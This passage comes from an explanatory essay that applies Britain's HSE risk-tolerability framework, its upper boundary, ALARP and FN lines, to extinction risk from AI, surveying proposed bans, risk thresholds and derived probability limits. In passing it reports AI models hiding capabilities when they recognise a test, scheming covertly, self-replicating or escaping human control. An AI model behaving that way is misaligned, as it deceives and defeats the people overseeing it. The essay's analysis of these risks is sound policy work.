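Häggström makes roughly this argument without relying on expected value. If GPT-5 had a 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected death toll would be 8,000, and he thinks this deserves very serious weight. But he does not call its release prohibited on that basis alone, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss comes close to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

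Counting future people makes the difficulty worse. The same 1 in a million chance means an average loss of 10 billion lives if we use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ potential future humans. Some of his larger figures, which assume space settlement or minds running on computers, give trillions of expected deaths even if the chance of extinction is 1 in 10³⁰. Häggström now considers such arguments an impractical detour, because people alive today have enough reason to object on their own behalf.

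He relies instead on the size of the gap between the acceptable probability and the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He places the acceptable probability far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below the present risk, but declines to say exactly where. This argument is enough for anyone who shares his estimate, but not for someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000.

### No control can be trusted

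The argument from control depends less on a precise estimate, because a supporter can point out that there are no grounds for confidence in any safeguard.

HSE prefers avoiding a hazard to controlling it. It says that having control measures does not mean an activity may go ahead, particularly when estimates of the risk are very uncertain. Its example is the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, which its inspectors would not license in Britain. Under some conditions, the nuclear reaction in an RBMK speeds up when the cooling water turns to steam. This produces more heat and more steam, and can lead to a runaway reaction.

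The RBMK reactor is a closer precedent for AI than the banned dyes and glazes. HSE objected to how the design behaves when something goes wrong, and cited no probability of an accident. But HSE licensed other reactors, so the precedent supports rejecting one way of building a technology, not the whole technology. Russell takes a similar view of AI. He told Whitworth that people can probably build superintelligent AI safely, by a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" that they are not following now.

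Häggström argues that the burden of proof belongs to developers rather than critics, and that developers should convincingly demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. He thinks they have utterly failed to do so. One of his reasons is that a model clever enough to recognise a test could hide what it can do. Russell likewise wants developers to satisfy regulators before release, as the makers of aircraft and medicines must.

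The burden of proof matters a great deal here because neither side can prove much. Critics who bear it have to defend an estimate such as Häggström's, which he admits others can contest. If developers bear it instead, not knowing the risk counts against them, so a critic can argue that the risk might be 10% or negligible and that nobody should release the system until someone knows which.

HSE's approach supports this in part. British law makes those who create a risk responsible for protecting people from it, and increasingly requires operators of severe hazards to submit a safety case, a written account of their controls. HSE also does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk, although it says a persistent absence may be indicative if people have searched thoroughly. Developers could hope to build up a record of such searches, but the fact that no previous model has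 caused extinction is weak evidence of safety, because anyone alive to examine the record would find the same thing.

Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They investigated and thought it very unlikely. Both Häggström and Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, consider this case relevant. Häggström emphasises that the physicists' report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". He sees a parallel in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which says that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating by itself and gathering resources, and that further research was needed.

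In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Browne takes a more favourable view of the physicists of 1945 than Häggström does. He says they at least ran the calculation and found the danger remote, whereas leading AI scientists now say that no technical means of controlling superintelligence is in sight. The two accounts are compatible. The physicists went ahead with less certainty than Häggström would want, but unlike AI developers, they had a theory from which to calculate the risk.

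### The public has not accepted the risk

HSE's other ground for calling a risk intolerable is that society's concerns about it cannot be allayed. Extinction from AI has several of the features that HSE says make people more averse to a hazard: it would kill many people at once, it is hard to judge intuitively, and it may leave later generations worse off.

Such concerns can outweigh a low probability. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The Health and Safety Commission, the body that HSE advised, then consulted on a licensing scheme for companies that run some outdoor activities for young people. It acknowledged that the historic risk of death was low, but the public wanted the scheme, and it came into force in 1996. The scheme did not ban the activities, however, and HSE expects that strict regulation will usually be enough to reassure people. A supporter of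 an AI ban therefore has to show that strict regulation would not be enough to reassure people about AI.

Anyone placing the risk above the boundary also has to show that society has rejected it, not just that society hasn't accepted it. HSE looks for evidence of rejection in democratic processes. Häggström cites polls that suggest a silent majority in the West for slowing down, but he also says that democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed, and that no such elections have taken place. That supports his complaint that companies are proceeding without permission, but by the same reasoning voters have not yet had a proper chance to refuse.

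### Everyone is exposed and nobody can leave

Even if a majority accepted the risk, the minority would still be exposed to it. People who live beside a chemical works can move away, at some cost, but nobody can move away from extinction. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell has called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth.

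In cases like this, medicine strictly requires a doctor to get the informed consent of each patient. Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman needs his consent too, but he sees why the rule does not transfer. If everyone had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affects many people, and the technological progress that created so much wealth would stop. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it is inappropriate to speak of informed consent when nobody has a veto, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic politics. He thinks companies would need it even if their systems were safe, since success would transform work and the rest of society.

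HSE reaches a similar compromise. It observes that people put up with much less risk when somebody else imposes it and they can do little about it, so it sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers. But that limit applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", which means HSE allows some risk without individual consent. Lack of consent therefore puts AI in the top region only if the risk is also above the public limit, and the argument from exposure depends partly on the argument from probability.

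### Who wants a ban, and what would end it

In October 2025, more than 800 prominent figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in every domain. They included Russell, Browne, and two of the most eminent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not sign, although Whitworth notes that both had signed a 2023 letter calling extinction risk from AI a global priority.

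According to RUSI's commentary, the prohibition would last until there was a scientific consensus that people can develop superintelligence safely, and widespread public consent to doing so. These conditions match HSE's two grounds for intolerability quite well. A scientific consensus would answer the doubt about control, and public consent would answer society's concerns. The conditions also fit the framework because HSE lets an activity leave the top region once it becomes safe enough.

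The Statement's conditions are harder to meet than HSE's, however. An operator can bring a chemical plant below the boundary by redesigning it and showing the regulator the results, but an AI developer cannot create a scientific consensus on its own. Even excellent evidence might leave a substantial minority of researchers unconvinced, and the conditions, as Browne gives them, do not specify how many dissenters would be too many.

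Browne adopts these conditions and adds a first step. He wants Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil, then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has long argued that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers propose a treaty to halt development and say that avoiding extinction would require coordination among all relevant companies and governments. The word "premature" implies that the halt could eventually end, though that could take a very long time. Russell told Whitworth that two of MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, see no way to make a safe superintelligence.

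Neither the Statement's two conditions nor Browne's plan includes a maximum probability of extinction. The framework allows this, since HSE has supported bans without citing one. But the lack of a limit affects what developers would have to do to get a ban lifted. Under the Statement, they would have to convince scientists and the public, whereas under Russell's proposal they would have to convince a regulator that the risk was below a fixed limit, which someone would first have to set.

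## The case for weighing the risk, and the case for another test

Many people who worry about extinction from AI do not want to ban it. Some would weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, or against AI's possible benefits to humanity, but they have to show that costs and benefits may count at all when everyone could die. Others think HSE drew its boundaries for a different kind of hazard, and would judge AI by a separate test. They have to say what that test is, and some of their proposals are about as strict as the boundary they would replace.

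### Accepting the risk that remains

Safety engineers expect some risk to remain however well they do their work. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York give the example of a nuclear power station, where there is always some chance of a radioactive spill. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make it less likely or less severe, and record what they did. The "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

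The three want AI developers to work like this from the start of development. They think developers too often test a finished model, find nothing wrong and call it safe. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only one part of that.

Extinction seems to break this method because its severity looks infinite, and their answer is to apply ALARP. ALARP would still take account of how many people could die. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, a page of guidance on major chemical sites, quotes legal advice that any judgement of gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A developer would therefore have to do far more to reduce a risk of extinction than to reduce a risk to one user.

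But ALARP applies only below the upper boundary, and one of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a risk is below it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that a new training method could reduce the risk of a model scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might accept what is left as residual risk. Even a tenfold reduction, however, does not show which of HSE's regions the remaining risk is in. That depends on how often scheming would lead to disaster, and a model with millions of users would have many opportunities to scheme.

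If the risk owner is the AI company, it accepts the remaining risk on behalf of everyone on Earth, whereas HSE wrote in 1992 that the final judgement belongs to the people who have to bear a risk. Elsewhere, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls for regulators, users and developers to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. If they agreed on a maximum before anyone applied ALARP, they would in effect be setting an upper boundary.

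### What happens when the rules forbid weighing

Another argument for weighing the risk is that people do it even when the rules forbid it. In its 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission wanted developers of high-risk systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines what happened when the Commission applied the same phrase to medical devices.

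In 2010, the European Commission objected to a technical standard that treated the phrase "as far as possible" as meaning ALARP. The standard then changed, and manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk without weighing economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices reported that it had become unclear when a manufacturer had done enough to start selling. Some consultants advised their clients to keep any economic analysis in a separate document. Certifiers now accept state-of-the-art safety measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced the risk as far as possible.

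Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that it is better to require reasonable measures, as the European Parliament proposed in 2023, because developers then have to explain how they compared costs with benefits. They wrote before the Act was final, but the history of medical devices is a good reason to be cautious about banning such comparisons.

This warning applies mainly to an infinite disproportion factor, which also gives developers no point at which they can stop reducing risk. It applies less to an upper boundary, because developers below the boundary can weigh costs openly. The drafts of the AI Act combined a ban with weighing. They prohibited some systems outright, such as manipulative ones, and the dispute over "as far as possible" concerned only the high-risk systems in the tier below.

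### What AI might give in return

The arguments so far compare the risk with the cost of safeguards. Others compare it with what AI might achieve.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, says he would accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter." He thinks forgoing advanced AI is not safe either, because humanity already faces other threats that AI may help avert.

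This means that both building AI and not building it carry a risk of extinction. Suppose that other threats have a 5% chance of ending humanity this century. If AI halved that chance but added a 2% risk of its own, the total would fall to about 4.5%, and building AI would be the safer choice. If AI cut the other risk by only a fifth, the total would rise to about 5.9%. These figures are invented, and it is very hard to know which case is closer to the truth.

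A 2% risk spread over twenty years is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's limit for members of the public. It would have to be spread over two centuries to meet that limit.

Nick Bostrom makes a different argument in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He considers only people who are already alive, although he is known for counting the enormous number who might live in the future. Everyone alive today will eventually die without a dramatic advance in medicine, which superintelligence might provide. He therefore compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

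This can justify very high risks. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 400. Even with a 90% chance of extinction, the expected number of years would still be 40. Few people would take that bet, partly because they care more about the next ten years than about ten years in the distant future. Bostrom allows for such preferences in some of his models, and still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

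But since Bostrom's question is when to build superintelligence, the same way of counting can favour delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If waiting a year reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, more of the people alive today would survive to benefit. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that could end, so someone who accepts Bostrom's premises could support it if they thought the extra time would reduce the risk enough.

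HSE's framework excludes both arguments once a risk is above the upper boundary, because benefits do not count there. Neither Aaronson nor Bostrom was writing about HSE. But anyone who uses their arguments against a ban based on the framework has to either deny that extinction risk can be above that boundary or claim that the benefits are among the exceptional reasons for which HSE would allow an intolerable activity to continue.

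The people whom superintelligence might kill are also the people who might live longer because of it, so perhaps nobody is being sacrificed. This is less plausible for a factory that endangers its neighbours.

That reply works only if the gains are very large. If success would add just 10 years to each life, a 20-year-old who expects to live another 60 years would break even at a 14% risk of extinction, and an 85-year-old who expects another 6 would break even at about 63%. At a 30% risk, the older person would gain years on average, but the younger would lose them. The younger person would have to take the risk anyway, and so needs the same kind of protection as the factory's neighbours.

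### Whether limits for chemical works apply to AI

A critic can also argue that AI should not be placed on HSE's triangle at all. Much of this argument comes from HSE's own caveats.

In paragraph 135 of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE confines its limit on multiple deaths to major industrial installations, and a company that trains AI models does not run one in the ordinary sense. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) add that HSE's single figure is not enough to define an FN line, so they had to take theirs from HSE's withdrawn circular on chemical sites. Their graph of it stops at 1,000 deaths, about one eight-millionth of the world's population.

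Stanley and colleagues, who are risk consultants, find that engineers often misuse these limits even in the industries HSE had in mind. The limit on individual risk stays the same however many others die in the same accident, but one common mistake is to divide it by the number of people at risk, so that a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for one person becomes 1 in a million for ten. Someone who made this mistake about extinction would divide HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year by eight billion and get 1 in 80 trillion.

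Others calculate one kind of risk and compare it with the limit for the other kind. People also easily forget that the limits cover all of a site's hazards together, so a single type of accident should use up only part of the allowance. Stanley and colleagues follow a rule of thumb that makes the limit for one type of accident ten times stricter. A limit that is too lax leaves people unprotected, and one that is too strict makes a company buy an expensive safety system it does not need. If specialists get this wrong for chemical reactors, anyone applying the limits to AI should be very careful.

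However, a supporter of a ban can avoid most of these problems. According to Stanley and colleagues, a hazardous site has to meet the limits on both individual and societal risk, so the supporter can rely on the individual limit alone, which doesn't need to be extended to larger numbers of deaths. The individual limit is the same whether one person or eight billion would die, so it can show that a risk of extinction is too high but not that it is low enough.

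A more difficult problem is that HSE's limits are yearly frequencies, and AI has no accident record from which to calculate one for extinction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers this the main argument against basing decisions on estimated risk. Experts have to rely on models and judgement, and they have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable. And if a risk estimate determines whether a company can release its product, the company has an incentive to produce a low one.

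Even if nobody can estimate the frequency, it does not follow that the risk is below the boundary. HSE placed 2-naphthylamine in the top region without citing a probability of death, because nobody could control exposure to it. The missing accident record therefore weakens the argument from probability much more than the argument that nobody can trust the controls. (How far to trust the existing estimates is a question for later.)

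### A British rule for a global risk

HSE also wrote its framework for Britain, mainly to explain its own decisions, so the framework is an odd basis for deciding whether anyone in the world may build a technology.

Koessler and colleagues cite a survey showing that countries set very different limits on the frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people. In Britain, the Health and Safety Commission considered a frequency above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. In Switzerland, the environment office sets the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion a year, which is 100,000 times stricter. An AI system built in either country could kill people in both.

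But the disagreement between Britain and Switzerland matters only if the risk falls between their limits. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year would exceed both, since extinction would kill far more than 1,000 people. The general approach has also spread beyond Britain. Koessler and colleagues list the American nuclear and aerospace industries and international shipping among its users, so people in many countries already accept that a risk can be too high to permit, even if they disagree about the limit.

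AI companies might object that a general-purpose model is more like electricity than like a chemical plant, because people can use it in more ways than its developer could foresee or prevent. Koessler and colleagues consider this concern valid and conclude that a regulator has to specify which harms the developer must answer for. They think limits on developers are especially justified when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held accountable. A system that escapes human control and kills everyone fits that description well. A terrorist's use of a model to build a weapon is a harder case, because someone else decides to attack.

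### Limits designed for AI

A critic who rejects HSE's limits still has to say how much danger is too much. International standards do not provide a ready answer. Most of the standards for managing AI risk were developed for systems with narrow purposes, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and scientists have not reached a stable consensus on newer general-purpose systems.

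The first safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from 2023 and 2024, rely mostly on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A company can test for such an ability much more easily than it can estimate the probability of an attack.

But the risk depends on more than a model's capabilities, including how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to disaster, and paid less attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way could be too strict or too lax, and nobody could tell which.

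They propose risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might be that a system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. At the time, they found only tangential scholarly work on using such thresholds for AI.

Their method has three steps. A company or regulator first chooses the maximum acceptable risk. Experts then describe how a capability could lead to harm, such as how instructions for a biological weapon could lead to deaths. Finally, they estimate how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the maximum, and set the capability threshold there. The company can then make its everyday decisions by testing capabilities, but it has a reason for where the threshold is set. It also has to choose the maximum before it knows how risky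 its new model is, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues allow benefits to influence the maximum tolerable risk. They describe how maritime regulators took aviation as a model of good safety, estimated its benefits from company revenue, and worked out how much benefit was needed to outweigh the risk of one death. The regulators then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work well for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances. Greater benefits would still permit a looser limit, and the limit could be very loose for someone who expects superintelligence to give everyone centuries of life.

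Benefits can affect decisions again after the maximum tolerable risk has been chosen. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds permits too much risk, but keep it because the capability is very useful. Koessler and colleagues would rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates improved.

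### Which limits no benefit can override

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Raman and colleagues wrote their recommendations partly in response, and they are much less willing to let benefits count. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. They would let regulators weigh benefits only while a risk is still approaching the intolerable level.

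They also want a margin of safety, so they set their thresholds below that level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful than sources such as the scientific literature for planning or carrying out an attack. For a model's ability to act on its own, they suggest self-replication could be a red line, with the threshold several levels below it. Some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because users can bypass nearly all of them.

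This is the closest of the AI proposals to HSE's top region, but Raman and colleagues define intolerable risks too broadly, including severe economic loss, inequality and unwelcome changes to social norms. Some benefits could probably justify a risk of severe economic loss, for example if the same system might cure several major diseases. An absolute limit is much easier to defend for extinction, which is irreversible and leaves nobody to compensate. Their proposal also does not always require an immediate halt when a threshold is crossed, and the developer may only have to manage the risk more carefully.

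Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, define risk tolerance as the total risk from AI that society is willing to accept. They think regulators should set it through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft. The agency's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

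In their system, experts then calculate how effective the safeguards must be at each level of capability to keep the risk below the tolerance. In an invented example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skills requires a certain level of security, meant to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A developer that cannot provide the required safeguards has to stop development until it can.

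Benefits can still affect the choice of tolerance. Where there is no regulation, Campos and colleagues let a developer depart from the norms of other industries if it justifies doing so, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. A developer can also treat the tolerance as a budget and use more of it on capabilities it expects to be especially valuable. But it may not exceed the total, however useful its product is, just as a factory could not exceed HSE's old limits on hazardous substances, however high its costs were.

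| Limit | How benefits can affect it | Whether benefits can justify exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper boundary | Practical considerations may influence where it is | No, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Early company capability thresholds | Each company decides | The company can proceed if it adds adequate safeguards |
| Risk thresholds of Koessler and colleagues | Greater benefits permit a looser limit | Yes, while estimates remain unreliable |
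| Intolerable risks of Raman and colleagues | Regulators may weigh them at lower levels of risk | No |
| Risk tolerance of Campos and colleagues | A cost-benefit analysis may justify a different level | No, and development stops if safeguards are inadequate |

A developer with adequate safeguards could continue under a strict tolerance, but Campos and colleagues write that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. In early 2025, they knew of no method that could give strong assurance that a large language model with dangerous capabilities was safe. Developers would therefore mostly have to stay below the tolerance by limiting what their systems can do. If regulators set a very low tolerance for extinction risk, they could effectively ban systems above a certain capability until someone found a reliable way to control them.

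A critic of HSE's framework may therefore reject it and still support a ban. The critic would also still need a limit on the chance of extinction, and regulators would have to set it themselves, because the examples that Campos and colleagues give concern damage to infrastructure and economic losses.

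## What probability of extinction would cross the boundary

HSE never set a limit for extinction, so anyone who wants one has to derive it. They can apply HSE's limit for a single person, extend its limit for accidents that kill many people, or start from a rule for some other hazard. A few researchers have also proposed limits for extinction itself. The most lenient of these limits is a million trillion times higher than the strictest, so the choice of method can determine whether a given risk is intolerable.

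### The limit for one person

HSE's limit on the risk of death for any member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. Because extinction would kill everyone, this also works as a limit on the yearly probability of extinction.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is very lenient when applied to extinction. It adds up to about a 1% chance per century, and a species that ran this risk permanently would last 10,000 years on average. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800,000 a year, and no regulator would license a factory that killed that many people. HSE recognises the same problem on a smaller scale, noting that a hazard can pose a low average risk to each person while the total risk across the population is still unacceptable.

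HSE is stricter about hazards that people can still avoid at little cost. When someone wants to build homes near a chemical plant, HSE advises against most significant developments if a hypothetical resident's risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. Its reason is that refusing new homes costs little compared with making an existing site safer. Nobody has built superintelligence yet either, so a supporter of a ban could argue for the same limit, which allows about a 0.1% chance of extinction a century, or 80,000 expected deaths a year. But the argument assumes that a ban would give up little, and people who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases would say that it would give up an enormous benefit.

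### Extending the limit for multiple deaths

HSE's limit for societal risk is a single point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. To extend the limit to other numbers of deaths, engineers usually draw an FN line through the point. Both axes of the graph are logarithmic, so a straight line has the form

F = C / Nᵃ

where F is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The slope of the line is −a, and C is the constant that makes it pass through HSE's point.

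With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that F multiplied by N is then the same everywhere on the line. At HSE's point the product is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01, so F = 0.01/N. For 8 billion deaths, the limit is 1 in 800 billion a year.

With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. C is then 0.5, and the limit for 8 billion deaths is about 8 in 10²¹ a year. This is 160 million times stricter than the limit with a slope of −1, although both lines pass through the same point.

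Engineers call a slope of −1 risk neutral because it gives equal weight to the probability and the number of deaths. A slope of −2 is risk averse. *Safety Standards*, teaching material from the Dutch university TU Delft, explains the steeper slope by public aversion to large accidents. People may mind 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths in traffic.

In *Risk Criteria*, a guide for the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, Lewis (2007) gives a more commercial reason. Suppose a company thinks it might not survive if accidents that killed 10 or more people happened more than once in 10 years, or accidents that killed 100 or more happened more than once in 300 years. A line through those two points has a slope of about −1.5. A line with the same slope through HSE's point gives a limit for extinction of about 1 in 10¹⁶ a year. But the reasoning depends on shareholders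 deserting the company, and it fails at death tolls far below extinction.

In a now-withdrawn circular on chemical sites, HSE's technical staff assumed a slope of −1, which they said HSE's risk policy unit had confirmed. HSE also told its inspectors to judge a site mainly by its expected deaths, since recent research had questioned formulas that are deliberately stricter for larger accidents. The circular's upper limit on expected deaths is 75,000, apparently in millionths of a death a year, because adding up what the line allows for every size of accident from 1 death to 1,000 gives 0.075 deaths a year. An activity whose only risk was extinction would meet this limit if the probability of extinction was below about 9 in a trillion a year.

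A slope of −1 is therefore the better choice for someone who wants an answer in HSE's terms, but HSE never endorsed extending the line this far. Going from 50 deaths to 8 billion multiplies the number by 160 million, and the circular's line seems to have stopped at about 1,000. Even for chemical sites, the risk consultants Burnup and Smith say that HSE has clearly defined limits on individual risk but only guidance on societal risk. Over such a wide range, even changing the slope from −1 to −1.1 makes the limit for extinction nearly seven times stricter. The starting point is also uncertain, since Lewis found that the upper lines of different regulators varied by a factor of over 100.

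The extension also treats extinction as just a very large accident. On a line with a slope of −1, the limit for killing all 8 billion people is only about 1% stricter than the limit for killing 7.9 billion, even though 100 million survivors could rebuild. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than the deaths of 7.9 billion people will find the limit for extinction too lenient.

### Whether an FN line is a consistent test

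Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to the whole method, arguing that FN limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Examples are easy to construct because an FN line tests each size of accident separately, and an activity fails if it exceeds the line at any point.

For example, the line F = 0.01/N allows accidents that kill 100 or more people up to once in 10,000 years. Suppose a plant can have only one kind of accident, which kills exactly 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 a year. The plant fails the test, although its expected deaths are only 0.011 a year. Another plant can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, with frequencies just below the line throughout. It passes with about 0.07 expected deaths a year, more than six times as many.

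A regulator who uses the line can also reject two designs but accept a coin toss between them. Suppose one design has a 1.5 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, and the other has a 1.5 in 100,000 chance each year of one that kills 1,000. Each is 50% over the limit. If the company tosses a coin to decide which to build, both probabilities halve and the project passes, even though the company will build a plant that the regulator would have rejected.

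Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. This avoids both problems but removes the upper boundary, because choosing the least harmful option sets no limit on how much harm is tolerable. A regulator could restore the boundary by setting a maximum for the average, much as HSE's circular did with expected deaths.

The regulator would still have to decide how bad extinction is. If it is exactly 8 billion times as bad as one death, the limit is close to the risk-neutral one. If it is worse than that, the regulator has to decide how much worse, which is as hard as choosing a slope.

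Defenders of FN lines mostly concede the faults but say the lines are still useful. HSE wrote that the method had proved helpful "in the absence of much else", and valued it for comparing industrial accidents with natural disasters. Lewis adds that an FN graph clearly shows the relationship between the size of accidents and their frequency, which an average hides. These are good reasons to draw the graph for a chemical plant, which can have accidents of many sizes. They are weaker for extinction, because the dispute is about a single point at the end of the line, and whoever sets the limit there has to defend that number directly.

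### Working down from nuclear power

Stuart Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year does not depend on an FN line. It is 10 to 100 times stricter than the meltdown limit he started from, but he did not explain to Whitworth why he made it that much stricter.

The step from the nuclear limit to Russell's figure is small if the limit should fall in proportion to the number of deaths. Suppose that a meltdown would kill 10,000 people. At the nuclear limit of 1 in 10 million a year, the expected deaths are 0.001 a year. Keeping expected deaths from extinction equally low would require a limit of 1 in 8 trillion a year. Under Russell's range, they would be between 8 and 80 a year. His figure is therefore best read as a minimum demand. It is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the nuclear limit, unless they think the benefits of AI are much greater than those of nuclear power.

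Russell has also supported the figure by comparing a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction from AI with the risk from an asteroid, according to Koch's account of his Munich talk. The comparison suggests that people might accept an artificial risk if it is no larger than a natural one they already face.

He seems to have kept to roughly the same limit since then. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies are "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", which fits a limit of 1 in 100 million and a risk of 10% to 50%. (As in Munich, that probably compares a yearly limit with a risk over a much longer period.)

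He also intends it as a strict condition. In *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, a September 2026 NDTV interview, he compares the safety requirements he wants to a barrier across a track. Simply slowing down, by contrast, would be like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, he says.

### The physicists who might have destroyed the Earth

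About 25 years earlier, physicists had a similar argument about their own experiments. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, in the United States, was designed to smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. Some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

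Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in space, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. If those collisions produced killer strangelets, the particles should have destroyed the Moon or many stars by now. One group used the observed rate of supernovae to calculate that the chance of a rapid catastrophe during RHIC's ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million, a bound it called "safe and stringent".

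The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper he revised in 2002. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths. He thought RHIC clearly would not have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

He then argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number of people, because people are normally averse to risk. They buy insurance, for example, even though the odds favour the insurer. A risk is therefore negligible only if the expected deaths are well below one. For a population of 6 billion, this means the chance of catastrophe over the whole experiment must be well below 1.6 in 10 billion.

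The figure of 120 expected deaths assumes the highest risk from RHIC that the supernova evidence allows, which is 2 in 100 million. Kent did not believe the risk was that high, and on current theory it was zero. He argued that anyone who relies on such a bound alone must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound allows. The physicists missed this when they wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. At the maximum risk their bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

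Kent derived an acceptable limit from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the risk to the most exposed people from rare natural events at a disposal site to be below 1 in a million a year. Such an event would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent assumed five. On that assumption, the policy ruled out anything above 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing this by the world's population of 6 billion gives a yearly extinction risk of just under 1 in 10¹⁵, and Kent concluded that the acceptable risk should be far lower.

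This is the same proportional reasoning as an FN line with a slope of −1. The resulting limit is about a thousand times stricter because radiation policy allows far fewer expected deaths than the 0.01 a year that HSE's limit allows for a chemical site.

But the starting point is open to question. By Kent's own account, the Board's general maximum for a waste site was 1 in 100,000 a year, and the most exposed group could include a few hundred people. With that maximum and a group of 300, the same calculation gives 1 in 2 trillion a year, close to the 1 in 800 billion calculated from HSE's point. Established policy may support a limit of around 1 in a trillion, but the extra factor of a thousand depends on which part of the policy one starts from.

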